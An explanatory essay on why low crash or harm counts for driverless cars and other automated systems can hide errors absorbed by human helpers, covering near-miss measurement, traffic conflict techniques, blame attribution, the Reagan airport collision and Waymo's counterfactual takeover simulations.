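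Researchers have watched people give this sort of help to delivery robots, the small wheeled machines that carry food and groceries along pavements. *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, by Hannah Pelikan, Stuart Reeves and Marina Cantarutti (2024), examines video of these robots among pedestrians. Close viewing showed that pedestrians noticed the robots, worked out where they were going and made room for them, although most hardly seemed to react. The paper describes the robots as being "granted passage" by the people around them. Anna Dobrosovestnova and colleagues (2022) studied more obvious help, from passers-by who freed delivery robots stuck in snow.

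A delivery company's log would probably record most of those trips as successes. But pedestrians make room for each other too, so some of this help would cancel out in a comparison. Video can show who moved aside, but it is harder to establish that they would otherwise have collided. Most of these adjustments probably prevented nothing worse than a blocked pavement.

When people fail to correct a system's error, they may also get the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 loss of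 Air France Flight 447. Public accounts of both focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the systems they were struggling to understand.

The remote assistant in Michigan is a plausible new example. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) reported a finding that the NTSB had not made. The assistant's answer was wrong, but Waymo chose to ask one remote person a yes-or-no question and let the answer override a correct stop. The NTSB hasn't said what the assistant could see on the screen, so we can't tell how much of the blame is fair.

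Other drivers can end up in the same position. In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, Koopman describes a robotaxi that turned left in front of an oncoming car. The car hit it, and someone in each vehicle was injured. The company put most of the fault on the car's driver for speeding. Koopman answers that the other driver's share of the fault doesn't make a bad decision to turn a safe one.

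Blame affects the data as well as people's reputations. A company that files such events under human error will record fewer software faults. An assistant who expects to be blamed has a reason not to report a near miss.

### The case for judging the whole system

Other safety researchers would say that the argument so far puts too much weight on whether the machine or the person deserves the credit. On their view, most safe activities depend on people correcting errors. Crews make errors on most flights, but passengers judge the airline by the result and don't conclude that flying is unsafe.

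Erik Hollnagel, a founder of resilience engineering, gave this view its best-known form. In a 2015 white paper, *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, he, Robert Wears and Jeffrey Braithwaite contrast two ideas of safety. Under the older idea, Safety-I, an organisation is safe when as little as possible goes wrong, and it learns by investigating failures. Safety-I treats people mostly as a source of error. Under Safety-II, an organisation is safe when as much as possible goes right, and people are valuable because they adjust to conditions that no designer foresaw. If something goes wrong once in 10,000 times, investigators following Safety-I study the one failure, while those following Safety-II also study the other 9,999 cases.

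A Safety-II researcher would see that agent B from the earlier example, whose reviewers catch nearly all of its many errors, is part of a team that performs as well as agent A's. They would want to know how the reviewers catch so many errors, so that the company doesn't accidentally make this harder. They would also notice that machines catch human errors. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who had run into the road from behind a parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. She had minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, and estimates that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If that estimate is right, the car's reaction partly made up for a danger it hadn't created.

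*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* applies the same idea to AI in laboratories. It criticises researchers who call AI models unsafe for lab work because they identify fewer than 70% of hazards. Even at that level, a model can be valuable for checking a scientist's work. If the scientist spots 80% of hazards, the AI spots 70%, and they miss hazards independently, both will miss only 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of hazards, compared with 20% for the scientist alone.

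How much the AI helps depends on whether it and the scientist miss hazards independently. If the AI also misses every hazard that the scientist misses, it adds nothing and the pair still miss 20%. If the scientist stops looking and trusts the AI's all-clear, they will miss 30%, more than the scientist missed alone. The paper recognises this danger and recommends measuring how far the errors overlap, but it calculates the gains in its table as if they overlap no more than chance would produce.

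The same arithmetic applies when people check a machine. A remote assistant who sees the same poor image as the software may well make the same mistake, and so may a reviewer who reads only an AI agent's summary of its own work.

### How long people can keep catching errors

Judging people and machine together works only while the people remain able to do their part. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation tends to undermine that ability. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator, who must then watch a machine that usually works and take over when it fails.

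People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little is happening. People also get worse at taking over from the machine, because skills fade without practice. Yet operators usually have to take over when something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than before. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get the least practice.

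In the laboratory case, if the scientist is tired and spots only 50% of hazards, the pair's failure rate rises from 6% to 15%. The AI's performance hasn't changed, so a test of the AI alone wouldn't reveal the difference.

Crashes have confirmed Bainbridge's worry. In March 2026 the NTSB found that overreliance on automation had contributed to two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system, which requires the driver to keep watching the road. The agency recommended better monitoring to detect distracted drivers. Most BlueCruise trips presumably end safely, and each safe trip gives the driver a little more reason to relax.

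These findings complicate Safety-II but don't refute it. Hollnagel and his colleagues want organisations to study how people keep things going right, which includes noticing when those people are tired or out of practice. A company misapplies Safety-II if it judges people and machine together without doing that study, then treats a clean joint record as a reason to cut the staff who helped produce it. A joint safety record helps predict next year's safety only if staffing, attention, skill and workload stay much the same, or if the company measures what happens when they change.

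Bystanders are harder to fit into this view than employees. A company can train its remote assistants, limit their hours and pay them, but it has no such arrangement with a bus driver in Atlanta or a father crossing the road in San Francisco. Austin's school district said it did not want to be part of the experiment during school hours, and Waymo's cars kept running. Even if the whole system had a lower injury rate, some people in it would be doing unpaid safety work, and bearing some of the risk when it failed, without having agreed to either. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how much work and risk there is, which nobody has measured.

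### What would tell the three readings apart

Some of the dispute is about values, such as whether fewer injuries overall can justify more risk near a school bus. The rest is about facts that somebody could find out, and the three readings of a clean record lead to different predictions about them.

| Factual question | The system rarely errs | People are absorbing its errors | People and system are safe together |
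|---|---|---|---|
| How often does the system make hazardous errors, including harmless ones? | Rarely | Often | Possibly often, but the team catches them |
| Do more near misses mean more harm later? | Only weakly, so injuries are the better guide | Yes, so near misses give early warning | It depends on whether the recoveries are reliable |
| Who prevented the harm in each close call? | Usually the system | Usually somebody outside it | Sometimes the system and sometimes a person |
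| Do people help the system more than they would help a human doing the same job? | No, or only slightly | Yes, substantially | Perhaps, but what matters is whether the help lasts |
| What happens if the people are fewer, busier or less attentive? | Harm rises slightly | Harm rises sharply | Harm rises unless somebody redesigns the work |

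## Whether near misses predict harm

If near misses predict harm, Austin's school bus videos were an early warning about Waymo's cars; otherwise, counting injuries makes more sense. Road-safety researchers have worked on this question since the 1960s, because serious crashes are so rare at any one junction that a city can wait years to learn whether the junction is dangerous.

### Counting close calls at the roadside

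Researchers at General Motors published the first practical version of the traffic conflict technique in 1967, in which observers count close calls between road users instead of waiting for crashes. *The Swedish Traffic Conflict Technique*, an observer's manual by Laureshyn and Várhelyi (2018), gives the definition that an international workshop in Oslo proposed in 1977: a traffic conflict is an observable situation in which road users come so close in space and time that they risk colliding if nobody changes speed or direction. The definition doesn't specify how close is too close, and each country developed its own rules. The American version counted braking and swerving without grading their severity.

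Lund University developed the Swedish version in the 1970s. Its observers train for a week, then stand at a junction with a form, a watch and a pencil for an hour or two at a time. For each conflict, they note who took evasive action first, estimate speeds and distances, and sketch what happened. They can collect this information before anyone is hurt, and they see the danger develop, whereas police usually have to reconstruct it after a crash.

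In 2000, researchers thought that watching one road site for 30 hours would yield enough serious near misses to judge its safety. By 2017, they found 75 to 80 hours barely enough, because roads in rich countries had become safer and near misses had become rarer too.

Paying people to stand at junctions is expensive, and the technique became less popular after the early 1990s. Automated video has revived it. Cameras, drones and lidar (laser scanners that measure distance directly) can now follow every road user at a junction, and software calculates how close they came to each other. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, a November 2026 review by Salah, Li and Wang, warns that a system can do well on standard vehicle-detection tests and still be unfit for counting conflicts. If it loses a pedestrian behind a van or swaps the identities of two cars, it can overlook a near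 miss or record one that didn't happen.

### The safety pyramid

Christer Hydén, who worked on the technique at Lund, drew the theory behind it as a pyramid in 1987. The base is ordinary encounters between road users. The levels above it are potential conflicts, slight conflicts, serious conflicts, crashes that only damage property and, at the top, crashes that injure or kill. An observer who knows the proportions between the levels can count serious conflicts for a few days and estimate how many crashes to expect in a year.

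*A method for analysing the traffic process in a safety perspective* (Svensson, 1998) gives Finnish and American figures for an average driver. The right-hand column below converts them to events per injury accident.

| Event | Average distance between events | Events per injury accident |
|---|---|---|
| Driver error | 2 km | 1,000,000 |
| Risky situation | 120 km | about 17,000 |
| Near-accident | 2,000 km | 1,000 |
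| Accident | 150,000 km | about 13 |
| Injury accident | 2,000,000 km | 1 |
| Fatal accident | 40,000,000 km | 0.05 |

By these figures, human drivers make about a million errors for every one that ends in an injury, though most of those errors are probably trivial.

The proportions also vary widely. Swedish studies that Svensson cites found between 1,000 and 30,000 serious conflicts for each injury accident in police records. A junction with 3,000 serious conflicts a year might have anywhere from one injury accident a decade to three a year.

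The shape isn't always a pyramid either. Svensson studied encounters between drivers and pedestrians at two junctions with traffic lights and one without, and found that few were very mild or very severe. Encounters with cars going straight ahead clustered in a narrow band of fairly high severity at the junction without lights, but spread over a wide range, much of it milder, where there were lights.

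Svensson suggests that the narrow band may be the safer pattern, because frequent, fairly close encounters keep people alert, while a long run of mild ones leaves them unprepared for the occasional severe one. Three junctions are too few to establish this, but if she is right, a fall in moderately close calls does not always mean that safety has improved.

### Measuring how close a near miss was

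A surrogate safety measure is any measure of safety based on events other than crashes. The most common one on the road is time to collision, the time left before two road users hit each other if both keep their present speed and direction:

time to collision = distance between them ÷ closing speed

A car 30 metres from a stationary van and approaching at 15 metres per second has a time to collision of 2 seconds. This value is defined only while the two vehicles are on a collision course. It changes from moment to moment, so researchers usually record the lowest value in each encounter, and many treat anything below 1.5 seconds as dangerous.

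Post-encroachment time also covers near misses in which the road users were never on a collision course. It is the time between one road user leaving the spot where their paths cross and the other arriving there. If a car reaches the spot 1.2 seconds after a cyclist clears it, the post-encroachment time is 1.2 seconds. Nobody can calculate it until the event is over, so it can't trigger a warning.

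The Swedish technique takes two measurements when somebody first brakes, swerves or otherwise tries to avoid a collision. Time-to-accident is the time left before the collision would occur, and conflicting speed is the speed of the person taking the action. If a driver travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) starts to brake 20.8 metres short of a pedestrian who has stepped into the road, the time-to-accident is 1.5 seconds and the conflicting speed is 50 km/h.

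Observers then plot the two numbers on a diagram with time-to-accident along the bottom and conflicting speed up the side. Curved lines divide the diagram into severity levels, and an event ranks higher if there was less time left or the speed was greater. Conflicts above level 26 count as serious, and the rest as slight.

Speed matters because a fast car needs longer to stop. To stop just in time, a driver must brake at a rate equal to the speed divided by twice the time-to-accident. With 1.5 seconds left, that is 2.8 metres per second squared at 30 km/h, which most drivers would manage easily. At 50 km/h it is 4.6, and at 90 km/h it is 8.3, about as hard as an ordinary car can brake on a dry road. A single time limit would put all three cases in the same class. A crash at 90 km/h would also do far more damage, so including speed brings the grade closer to the risk of injury.

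### How a good reaction hides a bad error

Suppose a driverless taxi pulls out and stops across the path of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the car's driver starts braking 1.5 seconds before the car would hit it. If the driver brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared, the car stops 8.8 metres short of the taxi, and the time to collision never falls much below 1.5 seconds. If the driver brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the car stops only 1.5 metres short, and the time to collision falls to 0.8 seconds.

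The taxi made the same error both times, but a researcher who counts only encounters with a time to collision below 1 second will record a near miss with the second driver and nothing with the first. Post-encroachment time can be even more misleading, because a driver who stops and waits for the taxi to clear the lane may produce a gap of several seconds, which looks safe.

*In search of surrogate safety indicators for vulnerable road users*, a review of measures for studying pedestrians and cyclists, explains that the lowest time to collision and the post-encroachment time both describe how an encounter turned out. They therefore can't separate the danger somebody created from the skill of whoever escaped it.

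Near-miss records can hide the same errors that crash records hide. If other drivers are especially careful around driverless taxis, they will leave larger gaps as well as having fewer crashes. The taxis' near-miss rate will then look good for the same reason as their crash rate, so measuring near misses instead of crashes will not remove the bias.

Measuring at the moment evasive action begins reduces the bias. Both drivers in the example have a time-to-accident of 1.5 seconds and a conflicting speed of 50 km/h, so the Swedish technique gives the two events the same grade regardless of how well each driver braked.

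The time-to-accident still depends on how soon the other driver noticed the error. A driver who had been watching the taxi warily might start to brake with 3 seconds left, and the same error would then count as slight. Measuring the time left when the taxi first entered the lane would remove more of the bias, though someone would then have to decide exactly when the error began. Someone would also have to work out which party avoided the crash, because a time-to-accident of 1.5 seconds doesn't show who caused the danger.

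Counting evasive actions alone is an unreliable way to measure danger on the road. A pedestrian who runs may be escaping a car or just hurrying, and two road users can miss each other by centimetres without either noticing. Some crashes involve no evasive action.

### Estimating crashes from near misses

Even an accurate count of near misses doesn't show how many crashes to expect. Researchers increasingly estimate the number of crashes with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the risk of floods larger than any on record. *NsBM-GAT* (2025) credits Songchitruksa and Tarko with the first concrete model of this kind for traffic, published in 2006.

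In one common version, researchers divide the observation period into blocks, such as one cycle of the traffic lights, and keep only the lowest time to collision in each block. They put a minus sign in front of it, so that higher numbers are closer to a crash, which happens at zero. Then they fit a curve called the generalised extreme value distribution to these numbers and use it to estimate the probability of reaching zero.

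The curve has three parameters. The location, μ, shows roughly where the typical block falls, and the scale, σ, how widely blocks vary. The shape, ξ, determines how quickly the most extreme values become rarer. The probability of a crash in one block is:

1 − exp(−[1 + ξ(0 − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

When the shape is exactly 0, this becomes 1 − exp(−exp(−(0 − μ)/σ)).

If a junction has a location of −1.5 seconds and a scale of 0.3 seconds, the closest call in a typical block leaves about a second and a half. A crash is then (0 + 1.5) ÷ 0.3 = 5 scale units from the location. The table shows the results for three values of the shape.

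| Shape | Blocks with a time to collision below 1 s | Below 0.5 s | Probability of a crash per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 3.5% | 0.0067 |
| −0.1 | 15% | 1.7% | 0.001 |
| −0.2 | 12% | 0.4% | 0 |

The model predicts a crash at the junction about every 150 blocks with a shape of 0, and about every 1,000 blocks with a shape of −0.1. With a shape of −0.2, the curve ends exactly at zero, which implies that a crash can never happen.

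Yet the three curves predict similar numbers of the events that observers see. In 100 blocks they predict about 17, 15 and 12 events with a time to collision below 1 second, and chance alone could easily produce differences of that size. The few closest calls hold the information needed to tell the curves apart. *Trajectory-based real-time pedestrian crash prediction at intersections* (2025) acknowledges that the shape parameter is hard to estimate accurately. A predicted crash rate can therefore look precise even though it depends almost entirely on a parameter that the data barely determine.

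Other researchers keep every event beyond a chosen threshold instead of using blocks. This uses more of the data, but according to *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation* (2025), an arbitrary threshold can bias the result. The paper estimates the threshold from the data instead, and tests this method on conflicts at three junctions with traffic lights in Surrey, British Columbia.

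Recent models also allow for speed, distance and road layout. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (Anis, Zhou and Lord, 2025) uses recordings from self-driving cars at 28 sites on Biscayne Boulevard in Miami. It includes near misses with kerbs and medians as well as other vehicles. Its model scored between 0.75 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the paper defines crash risk as the chance that the time to collision falls below a set limit, so a high score doesn't by itself show that the model can predict crashes.

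Better statistics also can't remove the bias caused by other people's reactions. A model fitted to the gaps that alert drivers leave will estimate how often alert drivers crash. If those drivers later get used to driverless taxis and become less alert, the estimate will be too low.

### What the validation studies found

Guo and colleagues proposed two tests of whether near-crashes predict crashes in naturalistic driving studies, which record people driving instrumented cars in everyday traffic. Near-crashes and crashes should have similar causes, and they should be frequent in the same circumstances.

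Hydén addressed the first test in the 1980s by comparing the time-to-accident and speed in conflicts with estimates of both from in-depth investigations of accidents in the same city. He concluded that road users' interaction breaks down in a serious conflict much as it does before an accident. A Dutch team later filmed four locations for 22 months to capture accidents, compared the accidents with conflicts from 24 hours of observation, and also found significant similarities.

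Svensson showed in 1992 that serious traffic conflicts have a strong statistical relation to accidents in police records. Laureshyn and Várhelyi write that researchers can convert numbers of conflicts into numbers of accidents "with a reasonable accuracy", but a page later they list inaccurate conversion among the technique's weaknesses. The two statements are easier to reconcile if conflicts are a good guide to which of two junctions is more dangerous but a poor guide to how many accidents either will have.

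Almost all the validation studies in *In search of surrogate safety indicators for vulnerable road users* found a significant correlation between near misses and accidents. A 1985 American study found that conflicts predicted the expected number of accidents at least as well as past accident records did. But in a 1996 study of pedestrians, post-encroachment time did not correlate with accidents, although a measure based on time to collision did.

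Researchers have also tested whether observers agree. In the summer of 1983, teams from eight countries watched the same three junctions in Malmö, Sweden, for 47 hours over nine days. *An International Study on the Calibration of Traffic Conflict Techniques* (Kraay, 1985) reports that the teams together recorded nearly 1,000 different conflicts. The highest team count was over four times the lowest, partly because some teams included minor events that they would normally ignore. When teams recorded the same conflict, they largely agreed on how severe it was.

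The Malmö study shows that trained people agree on what a dangerous encounter looks like, but it wasn't designed to test whether such encounters predict accidents. Only two of the recorded conflicts ended in a collision, both minor. None of the drivers in those collisions had tried to avoid them, so an observer watching for braking would have had no warning. The Swedish team recorded only about half the events that video analysis put below 1.5 seconds.

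Johnsson (2020), in *Surrogate Measures of Safety with a Focus on Vulnerable Road Users*, attempted a much larger validation, analysing three weeks of video from each of 26 junctions in seven European countries. The countries' crash records were not comparable, so he could not test the measures across all the sites. Human observers and computers also identified different events as critical. Using only the Scandinavian junctions, he found that the lowest time to collision measured safety to some extent and that post-encroachment time did so less well.

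Johnsson also found that both measures rose with the number of times road users met. A busy junction has more near misses and more crashes because it has more traffic, so the two can correlate even if the near misses add no information about danger. A near-miss count is useful only if it predicts crashes better than a count of ordinary encounters does.

The largest recent study, *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026), compared hard braking recorded by Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,000 in Virginia. The researchers allowed for traffic and found that roads with more hard braking per mile had more crashes per mile in both states, even after they adjusted for road type, ramps and number of lanes. Hard braking was recorded on 18 times as many segments as crashes were. One short stretch near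 San Francisco, where traffic joining a freeway crosses traffic leaving it, had over 70 times the average hard-braking rate for Californian freeways and more than 80 crashes in ten years.

But the relation was about ten times stronger in Virginia than in California. Assuming the researchers used natural logarithms, doubling the hard-braking rate goes with 17% more crashes per mile in Virginia and only about 1.4% more in California. The braking data also came from 2025, while most of the crashes were years older. The study is good evidence that hard braking helps to find dangerous roads, but applying Virginia's figures to California would badly overestimate the effect.

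*Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) describes a smaller study that compared hard braking with 4.5 years of rear-end crashes at eight junctions with traffic lights. The study found a strong correlation, especially for braking more than 400 feet before the stop line.

Nearly all this research compares places, but judging a driverless fleet against human drivers requires the harder comparison between kinds of driver. A road with twice as many near misses as another probably has more crashes, because the same mix of people uses both. A driverless car might have twice as many near misses as a human driver but fewer crashes, if it can brake safely at distances that would be risky for a person. It might also have the same number of near misses but more crashes, if it makes errors that other drivers don't expect. Showing that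 near misses predict crashes in human traffic can't rule out either possibility.

### Thresholds, causes and Heinrich's triangle

Critics of near-miss research say that its results depend too much on how researchers define a near miss. In *Assessing Traffic Safety of Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction at Intersections, Mid-Block Crossings and Jaywalking*, Michelaraki, Orfanou and colleagues list studies that set the limit for a dangerous post-encroachment time at 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds, and others that report some risk even at 5 seconds. They find that such limits have been tested too little against real crash data. A researcher who chose a limit after seeing the results could make many junctions look safe or dangerous.

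The usual reply is that the right limit depends on the situation, since a gap of 1.5 seconds means something different between two bicycles than between a lorry and a child. That is a fair reason to use several limits, but not to choose them after seeing the data. Researchers can answer the criticism by fixing the limit in advance and showing how the results change with stricter and looser ones.

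The deeper objection is that serious harm may have different causes from minor harm, which would make a count of small events a poor guide to large ones. This dispute began in factories. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked on accident prevention for an American insurer, published a ratio of 300 accidents without injury and 29 with minor injuries for every one with a major injury. Many companies took this ratio, known as Heinrich's triangle, to mean that if they prevented small accidents, major ones would fall in proportion. Critics answered that the ratio varies between kinds of work, and that a chemical plant can prevent most slips and cut fingers without making an explosion any less likely.

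In the road evidence, the number of serious conflicts per injury accident varies thirtyfold, which supports the critics on fixed ratios. The evidence also supports a more modest claim, that near misses help to predict crashes of the same kind. A car that often passes stopped school buses probably has a higher chance of hitting a child there, but one that often scrapes bollards in car parks may not. The Swedish technique is meant to count only comparable events, so it requires a collision course and takes speed into account.

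Johnsson describes a version of this objection that applies even to events of the same kind. A serious conflict might be an early stage of a crash, so that every crash begins as a conflict and a certain share of conflicts become crashes. Or crashes might differ from the start from the conflicts that people escape, perhaps because nobody was looking. In that case, near misses come disproportionately from situations that people handle well. Nobody tried to avoid the Malmö collisions, which fits the second account, but there were only two.

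### The warnings at Reagan airport

On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided over the Potomac River as the jet came in to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) reports how many close approaches between helicopters and commercial aeroplanes came before the collision. The airport had 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings between October 2021 and December 2024.

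| Distance between the aircraft | Events | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 15,214 | 1 in 62 flights |
| Under 600 feet sideways and 400 feet vertically | 210 | 1 in about 4,500 |
| Under 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | 85 | 1 in about 11,000 |

The last two rows are subsets of the first, and nearly all the events happened while the aeroplane was landing. In *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic* (2025), issued six weeks after the collision, the NTSB called the risk on the route "intolerable". It calculated that a helicopter flying along the river's east bank at the maximum permitted height would pass only about 75 feet below an aeroplane approaching the runway that the jet was using.

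A different surrogate made Reagan airport look safer than average. Airliners carry a system that orders the pilots to climb or descend if another aircraft gets too close. Near the airport, it gave 13.9 such orders per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationwide, which put the airport 114th among 257. But the system doesn't give these orders below 900 feet, so the measure left out the part of the approach where the aircraft came closest. The collision happened at about 300 feet.

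Voluntary reports gave little warning either. Airline pilots filed 85 reports of close calls with helicopters near the airport between February 2020 and October 2024, or about 1.5 a month. Radar showed around 390 approaches a month within the widest limits in the table. The army had no near-miss reports from the area. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, had the position data, but nobody routinely analyzed it. The NTSB's finding on the probable cause included the FAA's failure to review the available data.

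It is easy to read too much into these counts after a disaster, because the report doesn't give the same counts for other airports and so can't show how often this many close approaches lead to a collision. But the counts could still have shown beforehand that a clean record was weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, 85 very close approaches without a collision are compatible with a risk of up to 3.5% per approach. At about 26 such approaches a year, that would allow almost one collision a year. Earlier collision-free years would lower the limit only if someone had counted the close approaches in them too.

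The counts have the same weakness as minimum gaps on the road. Radar recorded how far apart the aircraft were after any action the pilots took to keep clear. Controllers often let a helicopter crew who could see an aeroplane take responsibility for avoiding it, and the counts don't show when this happened. Many of the 15,214 events may have been routine cases in which the crew saw the aeroplane and kept away from it. On the night of the collision, the helicopter's crew said they had the jet in sight and asked to keep clear of it themselves, and the controller agreed. They repeated this about a minute and a half later, seconds before the collision.

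## Who prevented the crash

Radar near Reagan airport recorded how close the aircraft came, but not who kept them apart. Near-miss counts on the road have the same problem. A driver may brake for a driverless taxi that has pulled out, or the taxi may brake for a driver who has pulled out, and the gap between the cars may be the same in both cases. To find out who corrected whose error, somebody has to work out who reacted, who made the reaction necessary, and what would have happened without it.

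### Who acted first

Observers using the Swedish technique grade a conflict by whoever took evasive action first, whom Laureshyn and Várhelyi call the relevant road user. If both parties act at the same moment, the observer grades the conflict for each and uses the lower grade.

The first person to act isn't always the one who prevents the crash. Suppose a taxi starts to turn across a cyclist's path. The cyclist touches her brakes, and a moment later the taxi stops hard. An observer would record the cyclist as the relevant road user, although her braking alone might not have prevented the crash.

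It can also be hard to establish who took evasive action first. Johnsson and Laureshyn (2022), in *Identification of evasive action in traffic interactions and conflicts*, tried to detect the start of evasive action automatically, using video of right-turning vehicles and cyclists at seven European junctions. At each junction, an observer picked out 50 vehicles and 50 cyclists that had crossed without interacting with anyone else. Software then compared each road user in an encounter with the 50 undisturbed ones of the same type, and put the start of evasive action at the moment when the road user's movement no longer matched any of them.

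Four experienced observers timed the same events frame by frame, and with the best settings the software agreed closely with them. But this may not be enough to decide who acted first, because in one of the paper's examples the cyclist starts to react only two video frames (0.13 seconds) before the vehicle. The method also fails when a road user is already reacting to somebody else, because it relies on a comparison with undisturbed traffic. Johnsson and Laureshyn found that conflicts happen more often in those situations, probably because people have more to attend to.

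### Who made the reaction necessary

*Framework for a Conflict Typology Including Contributing Factors*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, instead divides every conflict between two road users into an initiator and a responder. The initiator is the first to do something surprising that the other must act on to avoid a conflict. Failing to do something can also count, such as not turning from a turn-only lane. The responder is the one who needs to act, whether or not they do, so a driver who is looking at a phone when a taxi pulls out is still the responder.

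Kusano and colleagues define surprise from the viewpoint of a third party who knows how traffic normally behaves in that place, rather than by how the two parties felt. Whether a taxi counts as the initiator therefore doesn't depend on whether the other driver overreacts or fails to notice what the taxi did.

They also keep these roles separate from legal fault. If a car brakes suddenly for a child and a tailgating driver hits it from behind, the car in front is the initiator, but the law would usually blame only the tailgater. Being the initiator also doesn't imply an error, since braking for a child is the right thing to do. Anyone counting a driverless car's hazardous errors would therefore have to judge separately whether each surprising action was justified.

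One car can be both a responder and an initiator within a few seconds. Suppose car A pulls out of a side road, car B brakes for it, and car C has to brake for B. Kusano and colleagues treat this as two conflicts. B is the responder in the first and the initiator in the second, unless C also has to react directly to A, in which case A is the initiator in both. If B is a driverless taxi, its operator could truthfully report either that the taxi responded to a conflict or that it initiated one.

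Defining surprise by normal traffic also has a drawback. If driverless taxis become common in a city and often stop in the road for no clear reason, a statistical model of the city's traffic would eventually class those stops as normal. The taxis might then no longer count as initiators, although the drivers behind them would still have to brake.

Without video, assigning the roles depends heavily on what people told the police. Kusano and colleagues used police codes to assign roles in urban crashes between vehicles and crossing pedestrians. They classed the driver as the initiator in 26% of the minor crashes, 14% of the more severe ones and 10% of those in a separate database of fatal crashes. The share may fall because drivers really do start fewer of the worst crashes, or because a pedestrian who has died can't dispute the driver's account.

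The case of Ben Fisher and his daughter in San Francisco could be classified in two ways under these definitions. A toddler falling in the road is surprising, which would make her the initiator and the Waymo the responder. A car moving off from a stop sign while people are still crossing is also surprising, which would reverse the roles. Fisher and Waymo also disagree about whether he or the car acted first. The car's recordings could probably settle the order of events, but determining whether the car would have stopped without him requires a simulation.

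### Replaying a drive without the safety driver

A counterfactual simulation replays a recorded event with one person's action changed. Waymo used this method to study its early test drives, in which a trained safety driver sat behind the wheel and could take over at any time. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, wanted to know what would have happened if the safety drivers had left the software in control. They analysed each takeover in stages:

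1. They gave the software the car's position, speed and sensor recordings from just before the takeover, and simulated what it would have done over the next few seconds. They used the version that was running that day, because later versions had learned from these same events.
2. They checked whether the simulated car would have overlapped with the recorded path of anyone else. If it didn't, they counted no contact.
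3. If it did, they asked whether the other person would have reacted differently to the simulated car. Where that seemed likely, they replaced the recorded path with one from a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision.
4. If the two still touched, they estimated the severity from the speed and angle of the impact and from what the car had hit.

The third stage matters because people react to what a car does. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that starts to slow for a pedestrian on the pavement. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again, so the driver behind never has to brake. If the simulated Waymo keeps slowing while the car behind follows its recorded path, the two will collide. In reality, the driver behind would probably have slowed down too.

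The study covers 6.1 million miles with safety drivers around Phoenix in 2019, and 65,000 miles with nobody behind the wheel. Waymo's cars were in 20 actual contacts, and simulations predicted 27 more if the safety drivers had not taken over. Two of the actual contacts would have been somewhat worse without the takeover, so the researchers counted them by their simulated outcomes, giving totals of 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts.

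One of the 20 actual contacts happened with nobody behind the wheel. The other 19 happened on the miles with safety drivers, where the cars would have had an estimated 46 contacts without the takeovers. By that estimate, the safety drivers prevented about 59% of the contacts. A harm record for those miles would show 3.1 contacts per million miles, while the estimate for the software alone is 7.5.

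The researchers expected no injury in 30 of these 47 contacts. Eight were severe enough to set off an airbag, five of them simulated. In all eight, another driver had broken a rule or made an error, for example by running a red light or driving on the wrong side of the road. So the safety drivers were often protecting the car from other people's errors as well as from its own.

In some of the milder cases, it is harder to tell who initiated the collision. In four simulated collisions, another driver tried to pass on the right while the Waymo was slowing to turn right with its signal on. In three other events, one actual and two simulated, a pedestrian or cyclist ran into a Waymo that had just stopped. The researchers say the Waymo may have stopped in a way the other person didn't expect, which would make it the initiator even though the other person hit it.

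### Help that the simulation leaves in place

Predicting how other people would have reacted takes some guesswork. Waymo's model gave one fixed response to each situation, although real drivers' reactions vary. In the wrong-way case, the researchers assumed that the other driver was badly impaired or tired and would not react. The simulated Waymo stopped in its lane, and the other car hit it at 29 mph. A more alert driver might have avoided the crash in the simulation.

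Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some of the predicted collisions might not have happened, and that some events predicted to end without contact might have ended in a collision if the other person had been distracted. They suggest giving each event a probability of collision instead of a single outcome.

The simulation also removes only the safety driver's help, so the study doesn't measure how much other road users helped. If the simulation shows the Waymo braking too hard and the driver behind stopping in time, the result is "no contact", and the other driver's good reaction helps make the software look safe. Waymo simulated only takeovers, so the study also leaves out any event in which another driver had to brake hard while the safety driver did nothing.

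### Why counting takeovers is misleading

For years, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report takeovers, known as disengagements. A raw count of takeovers mostly measures caution and routine changes of control, so the distance cars drive between them is a poor way to rank companies. In Waymo's study, more than 99.9% of takeovers led to no contact in simulation. Contact occurred in the other 27, which implies more than 27,000 takeovers in total, or at least one every 226 miles on average.

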